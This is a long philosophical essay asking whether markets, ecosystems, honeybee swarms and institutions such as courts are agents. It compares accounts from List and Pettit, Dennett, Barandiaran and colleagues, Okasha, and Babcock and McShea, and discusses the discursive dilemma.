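# Are markets and ecosystems agents? Criteria for agency in distributed systems

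## What is being asked when someone calls a market or an ecosystem an agent?

In philosophy, an agent is broadly a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists argue over whether the word also applies to bacteria, robots, and groups such as companies and courts. Markets and ecosystems are among the harder cases. Each has many parts and nobody in charge, yet people describe its overall behavior with the same verbs they use for one another.

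A financial reporter writes that the bond market is unsettled, and a forester says that the forest is recovering. These are ordinary remarks and may well be true, but what would make them literally true?

Sometimes a statement about a group only summarizes facts about its members. A contributor to Minds Online, an online philosophy conference, uses the philosopher John Searle's example of someone saying that the people in a park ran for the gazebo because they expected rain and did not want to get wet. This need only mean that each person expected rain, wanted to stay dry and ran. Similarly, the bond market is unsettled in this sense if most bond traders are nervous. At the other extreme, some groups count as agents in their own right because the group as a whole meets the criteria for agency that an individual has to meet.

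The forester's remark fits neither pattern. After a fire the dead trees stay dead, but the forest recovers as new trees close the canopy and the old mix of species returns. "Unsettled" can work in the same way, since bond prices may swing more than usual on a day when every trader is calm. The philosopher Peacock, in *Ecosystems*, uses health to explain emergent properties, which belong to a complex system but not to its parts. A person is healthy in a quite different sense from a cell in that person's body. Recovery and volatility are also emergent properties, so both sentences can be literally true of the whole without the whole being an agent. Someone who calls the market or the forest an agent is claiming something more, and could mean any of several things.

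### Markets, ecosystems and their edges

A system is a set of parts that affect one another enough for it to be useful to describe the state of the whole. In a distributed system the behaviour of the whole comes from many interacting parts, none of which directs it. (Computer scientists often keep the phrase for networks of machines that share a task. The sense that covers markets and forests is wider.)

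According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), markets are institutions in which individuals or groups exchange goods and services, usually for money, so that prices form. The concept also includes the large-scale effects of many exchanges, such as a change in the overall price level. Participants are often "price takers", who treat the price as given and choose only how much to buy or sell. The price still depends on what all of them do together, which makes a competitive market a clear example of a distributed system.

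An economy includes markets, but also households, firms, the legal framework and, in many countries, a state sector. A corporation trades in markets but is typically a hierarchy inside, with people at the top who can give instructions. This matters for agency because the company that runs a stock exchange has directors who can decide things in its name, while the share market it hosts has none.

The botanist Arthur Tansley first used the word "ecosystem" in print in 1935. He meant "the whole system (in the sense of physics)", including both the organisms and the physical factors that make up their environment. Peacock gives the example of a body of topsoil, which as an ecosystem includes the plants and microorganisms, the minerals in the soil crumbs, the soil water, and the air between the crumbs.

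An ecosystem's air is continuous with the atmosphere of the whole Earth, so it is hard to say where the ecosystem stops. Peacock proposes feedback as one non-arbitrary test. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere affects living things and they affect it in turn, so it belongs inside the ecosystem. Ultraviolet light arriving at the top of the atmosphere also affects life, but nothing alive changes the Sun's output, so the light counts as an outside influence. The test works well at the edge of space but badly below it, because life has affected nearly everything from the top of the stratosphere down to several kilometres into the crust. Peacock accepts that, in the most inclusive sense, there is only one ecosystem. Tansley argued that an ecosystem has an identity because it holds a "relative dynamic equilibrium". On Peacock's reading, this lets an ecologist pick out a smaller system by its cycles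 of energy, materials, food or information.

Ecologists have not agreed on this answer or any other. In *Communities and Ecosystems*, the ecologist Newman lists twelve current uses of the term "ecosystem", some based on habitat, others on nutrient cycling, climate, or the services the system provides to people. He also reports a mid-1990s review by Michael Palmer and Peter White of 26 textbook definitions. Only one treated communities and ecosystems as organised wholes. Thirteen included interaction without requiring the parts to form an integrated or discrete unit, and twelve were purely operational. Newman leaves open whether ecosystems exist independently of the people who study them or are fictions that help research without naming anything real. He thinks most ecologists do not care, and that research has gone on perfectly well. The answer starts to matter in disputes, such as when a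 developer argues that her property lies outside an ecosystem that others want to manage.

A system's boundary matters for agency because we can't tell whether the system did something without knowing what belongs to it. If beetles kill half the pines in a forest, the forest has thinned itself only if the beetles are part of it, rather than part of its surroundings. The same problem arises in the bond market, where a central bank that buys bonds to calm prices could count as a participant or as an outsider intervening in the market.

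Vague edges alone do not rule out agency. People are agents even though the human body is full of bacteria and constantly exchanges air, water and food with its surroundings. A boundary that had to move with each question would be a bigger problem, because one collection of things would have the supposed goal and a different collection would do the supposed acting.

### Four claims made with one word

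Someone who calls a system an agent may be making any of several claims, which differ greatly in strength: that it has effects, that it is goal-directed, that it acts on beliefs and desires, or that it is answerable for what it does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in a very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", because whenever things interact causally, we can describe them as acting on each other. A river, for example, acts on the valley it cuts, the silt it carries to the sea and the towns it sometimes floods.

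A thermostat is goal-directed in the sense that it reaches or keeps a certain state from many starting points and after many disturbances. If it is set to 20 degrees and someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. We can't infer from this whether the thermostat wants the room to be warm. Ecologists make roughly this kind of claim when they say that an ecosystem tends to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, provided that the disturbance is not too large.

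A robot that collects cans is a simple case of acting on beliefs and desires. The example is associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who has written at length on whether groups can be agents. The robot needs a representation of where the cans are, meaning a state that tracks a condition in the world and guides what the robot does, and another state that settles what to do about the cans. If someone moves a can, the robot changes course. An onlooker can predict its behavior quite well by supposing that it believes there is a can by the door and wants to pick it up.

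This is close to what philosophers of action usually have in mind. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Whether a robot really has such states is disputed. Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for the standard theory, thought that only creatures with language could have them. But even people who would deny that the robot has beliefs can see that, unlike the thermostat, it keeps track of separate objects and fits its movements to where they are.

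A person is also answerable for what she does. Others can ask why she did something, and she can give her reasons, accept criticism or apologise. If the robot crushes a can that somebody wanted to keep, that person complains to the robot's owner. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that persons are distinctive in being able to reflect on their own motives and want to be rid of a desire they have, and this capacity may explain part of the difference.

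People easily slip between these claims when they talk about markets. In the sentence "the bond market punished the government for its budget", the known facts are that investors sold the government's bonds after the budget and that the government now pays more to borrow. That is an effect. Nobody disputes that markets have effects of this size, and the evidence offered for sentences like this one is nearly always evidence of an effect. Showing that the market was goal-directed would require evidence that it tends towards some particular state, and would have reached it by another route if, say, the largest funds had stayed out. Still more evidence would be needed to show that the market itself, as distinct from the people trading in it, judged the budget reckless and wanted a different one. The verb "punish" also suggests answerability, because punishment can be unjust and whoever inflicts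 it can owe an explanation.

Most accounts of agency leave open whether an agent must be conscious. Defenders of the standard theory point out that it does not require an agent to deliberate consciously about its beliefs and desires. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues find a "minimal agency" in bacteria, which on their account requires no mental representation of a goal. So the bond market may well feel nothing, but that alone is not a reason to deny that it is an agent, and an argument that it is an agent would not show that it feels anything.

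### Is having effects enough?

Some writers think the weakest claim is the right one. The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour used "actant" for any source of action, human or not. Bennett (2010), in *Vibrant Matter*, quotes his definition: "any entity that modifies another entity in a trial".

Latour (2014), in *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, argues that people first list what something does and then name an agent that does it. A pad of cotton absorbs water on a laboratory bench, and afterwards people call it hydrophilic. In January 1969 astronomers saw a spike grow on a screen, and when it appeared again they concluded that they had found an optical pulsar. For Latour an agent's name stands for such a list, and a scholar must always be able to get back from the name to the list. His example of how this goes wrong is "capitalism", to which readers rush to assign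 attributes as if these followed from its mere existence.

The warning also applies to "the market." If the phrase is shorthand for many trades, a commentator cannot then say that the market caused them. Latour allows many kinds of things to count as agents, but he is much stricter than most financial journalists about how their names may then be used.

Bennett, a political theorist, applies the idea to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected 50 million people and shut down more than a hundred power plants, including 22 nuclear reactors. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline for initially unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of current over the transmission lines. A brush fire burnt one line, others touched trees, and each lost line put more load on the rest. Protective equipment disconnected power plants one after another as conditions threatened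 to damage them, and each disconnection made conditions worse for the plants still connected. Twenty generators along Lake Erie tripped within one minute.

The electricity market helped cause the blackout by creating a shortage of reactive power, in which current and voltage are out of step. Reactive power does not itself turn a motor, but it maintains the voltage that an alternating-current grid depends on. Because it dissipates over distance, plants do best to generate it near customers. In 1992, legislation separated the production of electricity from its distribution in the United States, and long-distance trading grew. Heavily loaded lines consume more reactive power, but plants had no financial incentive to make it, since doing so reduced the power they could sell. According to Bennett, those who had argued for the new rules did not foresee the shortage.

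Bennett concludes that no single doer caused the blackout. The grid was an "assemblage", an ad hoc grouping of people, firms, laws, wires, trees and electrons with no central head. The grouping itself had the power to cause a blackout, over and above the force of each member. She adds that such a grouping can be blamed only in a loose sense. In a passage in *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (2013), on the blog Synthetic Zero, she says that this agency is not the strong kind traditionally attributed to humans or God.

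The media theorist Cubitt (2010) objects to the diagnosis. He attributes the blackout to energy companies putting profit before safe and reliable supply, not to an emergent property of a chaotic network. There were software bugs, and power lines overheated and sparked against trees that nobody had trimmed. His account overlaps with Bennett's more than his tone suggests, because she too lists trading companies that exploited the grid without maintaining it. They disagree about which of the listed factors explain the blackout. Cubitt has a point here, whatever one thinks of energy companies. The tree and the firm that failed to trim it are both actants, but only the firm could have had a reason to trim it and acted on that reason. A vocabulary that describes both simply as producing effects cannot express this difference.

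Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, treats the distinction between doings and mere happenings as basic, because how people explain and appraise a thing depends on which of the two they take it to be. If having effects is enough for agency, everything counts as a doing. Markets are then agents, but so are rivers, and calling the bond market an agent tells people nothing new about it. Bennett writes, for example, that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". Current divides among the available paths according to their impedance, and an engineer who calculates the split gains nothing from adding that the current chose it. Describing the can-collecting robot in terms of belief and desire at least helps an onlooker predict its next move.

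Bennett could answer that agency comes in degrees, since she describes it as a continuum. Her purpose is partly political. She wants people to notice what wires, trees and electrons contribute to events, so that they make better decisions about energy and the environment. One can share that purpose and still think that ranking things by the size of their effects puts them in the wrong order. A hurricane has far larger effects than a person or a thermostat, but even the thermostat is closer to what people have in mind when they wonder whether a market is pursuing something.

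## What must a system do to count as an agent?

A system must do more than have effects to count as an agent, but people disagree about what else is required. Much of the disagreement arises because they use the word for different purposes. A political philosopher may want to know which groups can make a promise, while a biologist wants to know how a bacterium differs from a whirlpool.

A honeybee swarm looking for a new home is a good test case for the main proposals. It has thousands of members and no leader, and biologists know in unusual detail how it reaches a decision.

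### How a swarm finds a home

In spring, a crowded colony of European honeybees splits. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they hang in a cluster, usually from a branch, until they find a hole to live in. The queen plays no part in choosing it. *Evidence of Critical Dynamics in Movements of Bees inside a Hive* points out that a wrong choice can destroy the colony.

A scout that finds a hollow tree inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and runs again. The angle of the run gives the tree's direction relative to the sun, and its duration gives the distance. She repeats the run many more times for a good site than for a poor one. Other scouts follow the dance, fly out to the tree, and come back to dance for it if they find it suitable. According to *The neglected bee trees*, a study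 of feral colonies in European beech forests, every scout eventually stops dancing, however good her site is. A site therefore retains support only if its dancers keep recruiting replacements, and support for the poorer sites fades over hours or days.

Scouts also interfere with one another. A scout committed to one site may butt a bee dancing for another site and give a short buzz, called the stop signal. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a bee that receives several stop signals becomes undecided again. The swarm chooses a site once the number of scouts committed to it reaches a threshold, or quorum. Scouts then make a high piping sound in the cluster, the other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off.

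Most of the bees never see any of the sites, and most scouts see only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. So hardly any bee can compare them. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* adds that foraging bees do not compare food sources either, even though comparing would give the most accurate choice. Its explanation is that a group can choose well if each insect only judges whether the site she is visiting is good enough.

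The biologist Thomas Seeley has spent decades testing how well honeybee swarms choose nest sites. In an experiment published in 2001, he and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes, one very good and four merely acceptable. In four of the five trials, the swarm took the good box. If swarms chose at random, each would have a one in five chance of picking the good box, and the chance of at least four of the five doing so would be less than 1%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the result, even though five trials is a small sample.

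Seeley and Kirk Visscher (2004) tested whether a honeybee swarm's scouts end their search for a nest site when all the dancers agree or when enough bees have gathered at one site. They offered swarms either one good box or five good boxes close together. With five boxes, the dances still all pointed to one place, but the scouts spread out among the boxes, so a crowd took longer to form at any one entrance. These swarms began piping and took off later, as expected if the scouts respond to the number of bees at a site.

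In an experiment published in 2012, Seeley and several colleagues gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Scouts aimed their stop signals mainly at dancers from the other box.

A little algebra shows why this helps. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of bees committed to two equally good sites, and u the share still undecided. The model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* then comes down to

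dx₁/dt = γu + ρux₁ − αx₁ − βx₁x₂

with the same equation for x₂ once the labels are swapped. Undecided bees discover a site at rate γ, dancers recruit them at rate ρ, committed bees lose interest at rate α, and rival scouts stop them at rate β. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead of the first site, x₁ − x₂, grows at ρu − α times its current size. Without stop signals the two camps settle at equal strength with ρu smaller than α, so any small lead shrinks again and the swarm is stuck. Stop signals keep sending bees from both camps back to the undecided pool, which raises u. If they are frequent enough, and dancers recruit bees fast enough, ρu rises above α. Then a lead of a few bees grows until one site has won.

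### Goals, representations and a way of acting on them

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, governments, churches and similar bodies can be agents in their own right. They first work out what any agent needs, then ask whether a group could have it. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) states their answer as three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent has representations of how things are, such as a person's beliefs, and motivational states, such as desires or preferences, that determine its goals. It can also process both and act on them. The conditions concern what a system's states do, so it doesn't matter whether those states are in a brain, a computer or the minutes of a meeting.

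Anything that regularly ends up in the same place can seem to have a goal, so Pettit requires two kinds of robustness. Situational robustness means that the system keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances change, as the can-collecting robot does when someone moves a can. Internal robustness means that it keeps doing so when its own parts change. A firm that still fills its orders after half the staff have left has considerable internal robustness. Pettit (2023) later restates the account, starting from "purposive flexibility" and adding further conditions for human groups, including a voice in which the group speaks for itself.

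The swarm does well on these criteria. The number of bees backing each site serves as a representation, because it tracks how good the site is and guides where the swarm goes. The swarm's goal is a suitable cavity, and the quorum and the piping turn the scouts' support for a site into a flight. Its behaviour is robust in both senses, since swarms find homes in all sorts of surroundings and no single scout matters much, as every dancer soon retires and others take over.

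Most of the bees have no preference between the boxes, because they have not seen them. So "the swarm prefers the northern box" does not summarise what the individual bees prefer, unlike a remark about people running for a gazebo, which summarises what each of them wanted.

A state that can be mistaken about the world functions at least partly as a belief, and a bee swarm's tally of dancers seems to be such a state. The swarm that chose a mediocre box in Seeley and Buhrman's experiment seems to have made a mistake, because support for that box had grown out of proportion to its quality. This is a very limited kind of belief, since the swarm can represent little besides the merits of nest sites, and it cannot choose a goal other than finding a home.

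### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), examined what observers do when they explain behaviour by belief and desire, and when they are entitled to do so. An observer could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program. Its opponent instead assumes that it knows the position and wants to win, works out what it ought to do, and expects it to do that. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. He holds that if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and no further test is needed.

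Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, so agency would be a matter of taste if taking the stance were enough. Dennett raised this difficulty himself with the example of a lectern. One could predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everybody already knew it would not move, so the beliefs add nothing. A player who gives up the intentional stance towards a chess computer, however, loses predictions that she has no practical way of making otherwise.

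A defender of the charge can say that this shows only how limited people are, since beings who knew all the physics would never need to talk about beliefs. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can predict every physical event on Earth. They foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords as he places an order for shares. He could have placed the same order with different movements or words, and the effect on the stock market would have been the same. Martians who did not see this would have missed something real, however good their physics. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued more generally that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the facts that is shorter than listing them all, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

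People can choose whether to take the intentional stance toward a system, but they can't choose whether it works. But Dennett accepted that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same system and predict its behavior about equally well, with no deeper fact to show which was right.

The intentional stance works for the swarm up to a point. Someone who assumes that the swarm wants the best home it knows of will predict the right box most of the time, without knowing anything about dances. But Seeley and Visscher's experiment would puzzle her, because the swarm took longer to move when there were five good boxes in the same spot instead of one, though the extra boxes gave it no reason to wait. To predict the delay, she has to know how the scouts sense a quorum. Dennett expected such failures at the limits of any real system's competence, and people too have quirks that only their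 psychology explains. On his view the swarm still counts as an agent, though a simple and imperfectly rational one.

### Having something at stake

Many biologists and philosophers of biology think that accounts of agency based on goals and prediction leave out whether the outcome matters to the system itself. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the temperature matters only to the people in the room. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda distinguishes goal-directed systems whose goals come from a designer, such as thermostats and guided missiles, from those whose goals come from the system itself, such as cheetahs and amoebas, and counts only the second kind as agents.

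In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so that its boundary does not depend on where an observer draws it. The second is asymmetry, which means that the system must adjust its interaction with its surroundings to suit itself. A leaf in the wind and a flying bird both interact constantly with the air, but only the bird adjusts that interaction. The third is normativity, which means that what the system does can go well or badly by its own standard. For a bacterium, swimming towards sugar goes well because it needs food to survive.

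Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio take a closely related view in *Biological Autonomy* (2015), where they attribute agency to systems that maintain themselves. They start with what they call closure of constraints, in which each part of a system depends on others that depend on it in turn, and together the parts maintain the whole against constant decay. In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the chemicals that the enzymes work on, and the products of that work include new membrane and new enzymes. Agency is the part of this self-maintenance that involves dealing with the environment, for example by finding food.

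Fulda thinks that Moreno and Mossio show where agents are found in the physical world but fail to explain what agents do. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left because the gazelle went left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. One can understand this by knowing the cheetah's goal, but a description of how its cells maintain themselves does not help. An amoeba hunting its prey shows much the same pattern, though its machinery is entirely different.

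*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) groups Barandiaran and his co-authors with theorists who equate agency with a tendency to return to a preferred state, and objects that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat would all qualify. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and his co-authors, whose definition includes a condition about the system's own norms, presumably to exclude the thermostat. A flame is harder to exclude because it keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air. One can reply that it does not adjust how it interacts with its surroundings when fuel runs short. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require anticipation, meaning that an agent acts now in light of what may happen later.

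The swarm is a less clear case here than for List and Pettit or for Dennett. It has a boundary of sorts, because the bees cluster and travel together. It can change how it interacts with its surroundings by moving to a new home, and it has a lot at stake. But each bee digests its own food and repairs its own tissues, and the swarm does nothing quite like this. On a strict reading of self-maintenance, the bee is the agent and the swarm is a social arrangement among agents.

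Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart from Concepts of the Organism*, argues that the strict reading confuses organisms with agential individuals. Mann defines an organism as a body held together by a single metabolic network, so the bee is an organism and the colony is not. An agential individual is the largest unit whose parts direct their activity towards keeping the whole in existence. Mann compares the honeybee with Australia's solitary blue-banded bee. The two have similar bodies, but the blue-banded bee works for her own survival and reproduction, while the honeybee worker mostly works for the colony's. Mann therefore counts the colony as the agent, but admits that the male drones are a problem, since it is not clear that they put the colony first.

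### Agents at a chosen level of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders wanted to discuss the good and harm that software does without first settling whether it has a mind or free will, so they set undemanding conditions for agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without something outside directly causing the change. And it must be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

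Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call this set of features a "level of abstraction". One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches it through a long tournament sees it change how it plays in response to its defeats, so at that level it is adaptable. Someone who can read its program sees one fixed procedure for updating a table of numbers, so at that level its rules never change and it is not an agent.

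The same is true of the swarm. A person who records only where swarms settle will find that each swarm's tendency to fly north or south changes with what its scouts find, which looks like a change in the rules. But in the equation given earlier, the four rates stay fixed and only the shares of committed bees change. At the level of the equation, the swarm passes through a series of states under constant rules, so it fails the test of adaptability.

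This account faces the same objection as Dennett's, that agency now depends on how people choose to look at a system. Floridi and Sanders reply that an observer must state the level of abstraction and have a reason for choosing it, and that whether the system is an agent at that level is then a matter of fact. This is a fair reply, but it helps less when two people have good reasons for choosing different levels. An engineer repairing the noughts-and-crosses machine needs to read its program, while a player has good reason to ignore it. If both are right, we can't say whether the machine is an agent until we know what the answer will be used for.

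### Unity of purpose, and treating something as if it were an agent

Biologists often say that a plant wants light, that a gene is selfish, or that a bird chooses how many eggs to lay. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha asks when this way of talking is legitimate. He separates two claims that it can express: that organisms really are agents, and that treating them as if they were helps explain how they evolved.

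To show that a bird is really an agent, one must show that it has whatever agents have, whether that is goals, flexible behaviour or beliefs. The claim that a bird behaves as if it were an agent needs only to predict its behaviour correctly. For example, a biologist may suppose that a bird is trying to leave as many surviving young as possible, and the supposition is justified if it correctly predicts how many eggs the bird lays. The bird may have no such aim, and as-if explanations can be equally successful for genes, which have no aims of any kind.

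Even the as-if claim requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that the system's parts or traits must contribute to the same overall goal. If some work for a goal and others work against it, there is no single goal for the explanation to use. Most organisms meet this condition well because the genes in a body usually have equal chances of getting into its offspring, so they all gain when the body reproduces. But a few genes raise their own chances by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even where this makes the animal less fertile, and to that extent the animal has less unity of purpose.

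Animals in a group usually have limited common interests, since each has its own offspring to look after. Honeybee colonies are an exception. According to Mann, a typical hive has one fertile queen, 20,000 to 40,000 effectively sterile workers, and a few hundred drones. A worker's genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen's offspring, so she has little to gain from sending the swarm to a bad home. Scouts compete for recruits and silence one another, but they share the goal of finding a good home and differ only over which site to choose. They will all live in whichever hole the swarm chooses, so a scout has no separate stake in her own site winning.

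A further question is whether the swarm is really an agent or only usefully treated as one. Okasha is wary of claims that living things have real agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he says that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for the ability to respond to the same stimulus in different ways. If that is all agency means, biologists have always known that organisms have it.

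James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, is more hostile. He told the magazine that agency is a psychological concept that belongs in talk about people's intentions and deliberations, and that talk of an organism's decisions is shorthand for a mechanism. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, replies that by agency she means something physical and testable that involves no conscious desire or intention.

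On DiFrisco's view, the swarm would be at best an as-if agent, because the dances, stop signals and quorum explain everything it does. But it is doubtful that having a mechanism can settle whether something is a real agent. Human decisions presumably have a mechanism too, and few people think a complete neuroscience would show that humans had only ever behaved as if they were agents. DiFrisco can correctly answer that people, unlike swarms, can report on their own states of mind. But this makes real agency depend on self-report, or on the kind of mind that makes it possible, so infants and most animals become doubtful cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an opposing view, that beings incapable of intentional action can still be genuine agents.

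Dennett would not have accepted the distinction in this form. On his view, if treating the swarm as an agent works reliably and picks out a pattern that other descriptions miss, that is all it takes for the swarm to be a real agent. People who want to keep the distinction need to explain what else a real agent requires. The best candidate so far, from Barandiaran and from Moreno and Mossio, is that a real agent has something of its own at stake.

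### Agency by degrees

Most of these conditions seem to be all-or-nothing. But in *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea think that agency comes in degrees and isn't limited to living things.

One account of agency begins with goal-directed systems. Such a system shows persistence if it returns to its path after something knocks it off, and plasticity if it finds the path from different starting points. On this account, the guidance always comes from a field, meaning something larger that surrounds the system. For example, a dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung heap steers by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters put a small shield on its head to hide the sky, it cannot find its way. The beetle needs its nerves to make the journey, but the information about which way to go is in the light.

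Babcock and McShea hold that a system's agency depends on how much of its direction comes from within. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves out to sea because the current directs her. Another swimmer who goes the same way to get away from noisy children acts as an agent, because a want directs her, and that want is a state of her own brain. A rock falling down a well has hardly any agency, because it has no inner structure that controls any part of it. A bacterium has some, since it controls its flagellum. A beetle has much more, with many nested layers of control and several such systems working in parallel. Even a hurricane has a little, because its rotation as a whole directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

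On Babcock and McShea's account, oddly, a bacterium swimming up a trail of food has less agency than one swimming aimlessly where there is no food, because the trail partly controls it. The beetle with the shield on its head likewise gains agency when it gets lost. Babcock and McShea readily accept this. They say that agency, like many other biological traits, is most useful in moderation, and that creatures thrive by giving some of it up to their surroundings. Moreno and Mossio, as Babcock and McShea read them, would probably say instead that the aimless bacterium is not acting as an agent, because its swimming does nothing to keep it alive. Their view seems more convincing here, since most people want the idea of agency to have some connection with getting things done, and a measure that rises as the beetle loses its way seems to measure independence instead.

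The idea that agency comes in degrees still holds despite this objection. It fits the fact that a swarm is plainly more of an agent than a rock and less of one than a person. By Babcock and McShea's standard, the swarm should rank fairly high, since the dances, stop signals and quorum that direct the bees are all inside it. They say that for many behaviours an insect colony may be the agent and the single ant mainly a part of it. But they offer no way to calculate a score, and they describe the link between layers of control and degree of agency as a rule of thumb.

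### Does an agent need a centre?

None of these writers requires an agent to have a part that runs it. Even Babcock and McShea, who think that control always comes from above, mean control by a larger pattern, such as a hurricane's rotation, which no single piece of air controls. The bee swarm is evidence that a system can meet the conditions without a central controller. It tracks several possible nest sites, usually picks the best one and goes there, although the queen waits with the rest and hardly any bee knows more than one of the sites.

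If agency required a central controller, human beings would probably not qualify, since as far as anyone knows, no neuron is in charge of a brain. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* reports that researchers have found the interactions of animals in groups to be very similar to those of neurons in brain circuits, and Seeley and his colleagues drew the same comparison for stop signals.

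So having nobody in charge does not rule out the bond market as an agent. But the comparison with a swarm gives no reason to think the market is one, because bond traders do not share a home or a queen, as bees in a swarm do.

| Account | What an agent must have | The honeybee swarm |
|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Representations, goals, and a capacity to act on them, robust to changes in circumstances and in the parts | Meets the conditions, for one narrow goal |
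| Dennett | Behaviour that observers can predict reliably by ascribing beliefs and desires, where this captures a real pattern | Meets the condition, with lapses such as the delay over five good boxes |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde; Moreno and Mossio | A boundary of its own making, control over its dealings with its surroundings, and norms that come from keeping itself going | Disputed, because each bee has its own metabolism |
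| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at a stated level of description | Meets the conditions if one observes only where swarms settle; not adaptable at the level of the bees' fixed rules |
| Okasha | Unity of purpose, even to be usefully treated as an agent; more than this to be a real one | Has unity of purpose; whether it is a real agent is disputed |
| Babcock and McShea | Control from within, which comes in degrees | A fair amount, though nobody has measured it |

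## How do institutions differ from ecosystems and markets?

The word "institution" has two senses, and a market is an institution in only one of them. The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions in 1990 as "the rules of the game in a society", meaning the constraints people devise to shape how they deal with one another. Property law and queueing are institutions in this sense. A market is one too, or at least a bundle of them, since people could hardly trade without rules about who owns what and which promises they must keep.

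A court, a firm or a state is an institution in another sense, because it is an organised body with a procedure for deciding and acting in its own name. North called such bodies organisations and compared them to the teams that play the game. Something can be an institution in North's sense without being an agent. Marriage, for example, is such an institution, but it does not make decisions. Readers can easily confuse the two senses, and may conclude that markets are agents because markets are institutions and many philosophers count institutions such as courts as agents.

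### Three judges and an inconsistent court

A well-known argument that organised institutions are agents starts from a voting problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if and only if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced the defendant to confess. The judges vote as follows.

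| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it orders a retrial even though it finds that neither ground for one exists.

If the court votes only on the two grounds and derives the outcome from those votes, it refuses a retrial, although two of its three judges think the defendant should have one. If it votes only on the retrial, it orders one but cannot give a ground that most of its judges accept.

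This conflict need not be rare. If each judge used a coin toss to decide each ground, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of views. The conflict arises in the six where one judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second and the remaining judge accepts neither. The chance of conflict is therefore about 9%, and it approaches 25% as the panel grows. Real judges hear the same evidence rather than toss coins, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

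Changing the voting rule does not solve this problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three modest conditions: it must work whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member the same weight, and decide each question solely by the members' views on that question, in the same way for all questions. A court that wants to stay consistent has to give up at least one of these conditions. Most give up the last and let their answers to some questions determine their answers to others.

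Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma and argues that any group that avows purposes will run into it. The votes can be months apart. In his example, a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending, and in September it must decide whether to increase other spending too. Each of the three policies might have majority support, from different sets of members, but the party cannot carry out all three. If it wants anyone to rely on its announcements, it must let its earlier decisions constrain later ones, even when most members would prefer to forget them. Pettit describes this as imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole instead of on each member separately.

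### Attitudes that belong to the body

List and Pettit infer that such a body has attitudes of its own. They argue that it needs consistent judgments to act on, and that adopting the majority view on each question does not guarantee consistency. It therefore needs a procedure that sometimes leads it to a judgment most of its members reject. When that happens, counting the members' views on a question does not reveal the body's view.

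The gap between a court's conclusion and its judges' views can be wider than in the retrial case. Suppose there are three possible grounds for a retrial, and each of three judges accepts a different one. All three believe that the defendant should have a retrial, but each ground loses by two votes to one. A court that votes on the grounds therefore refuses the retrial, even though none of its judges agrees with that conclusion.

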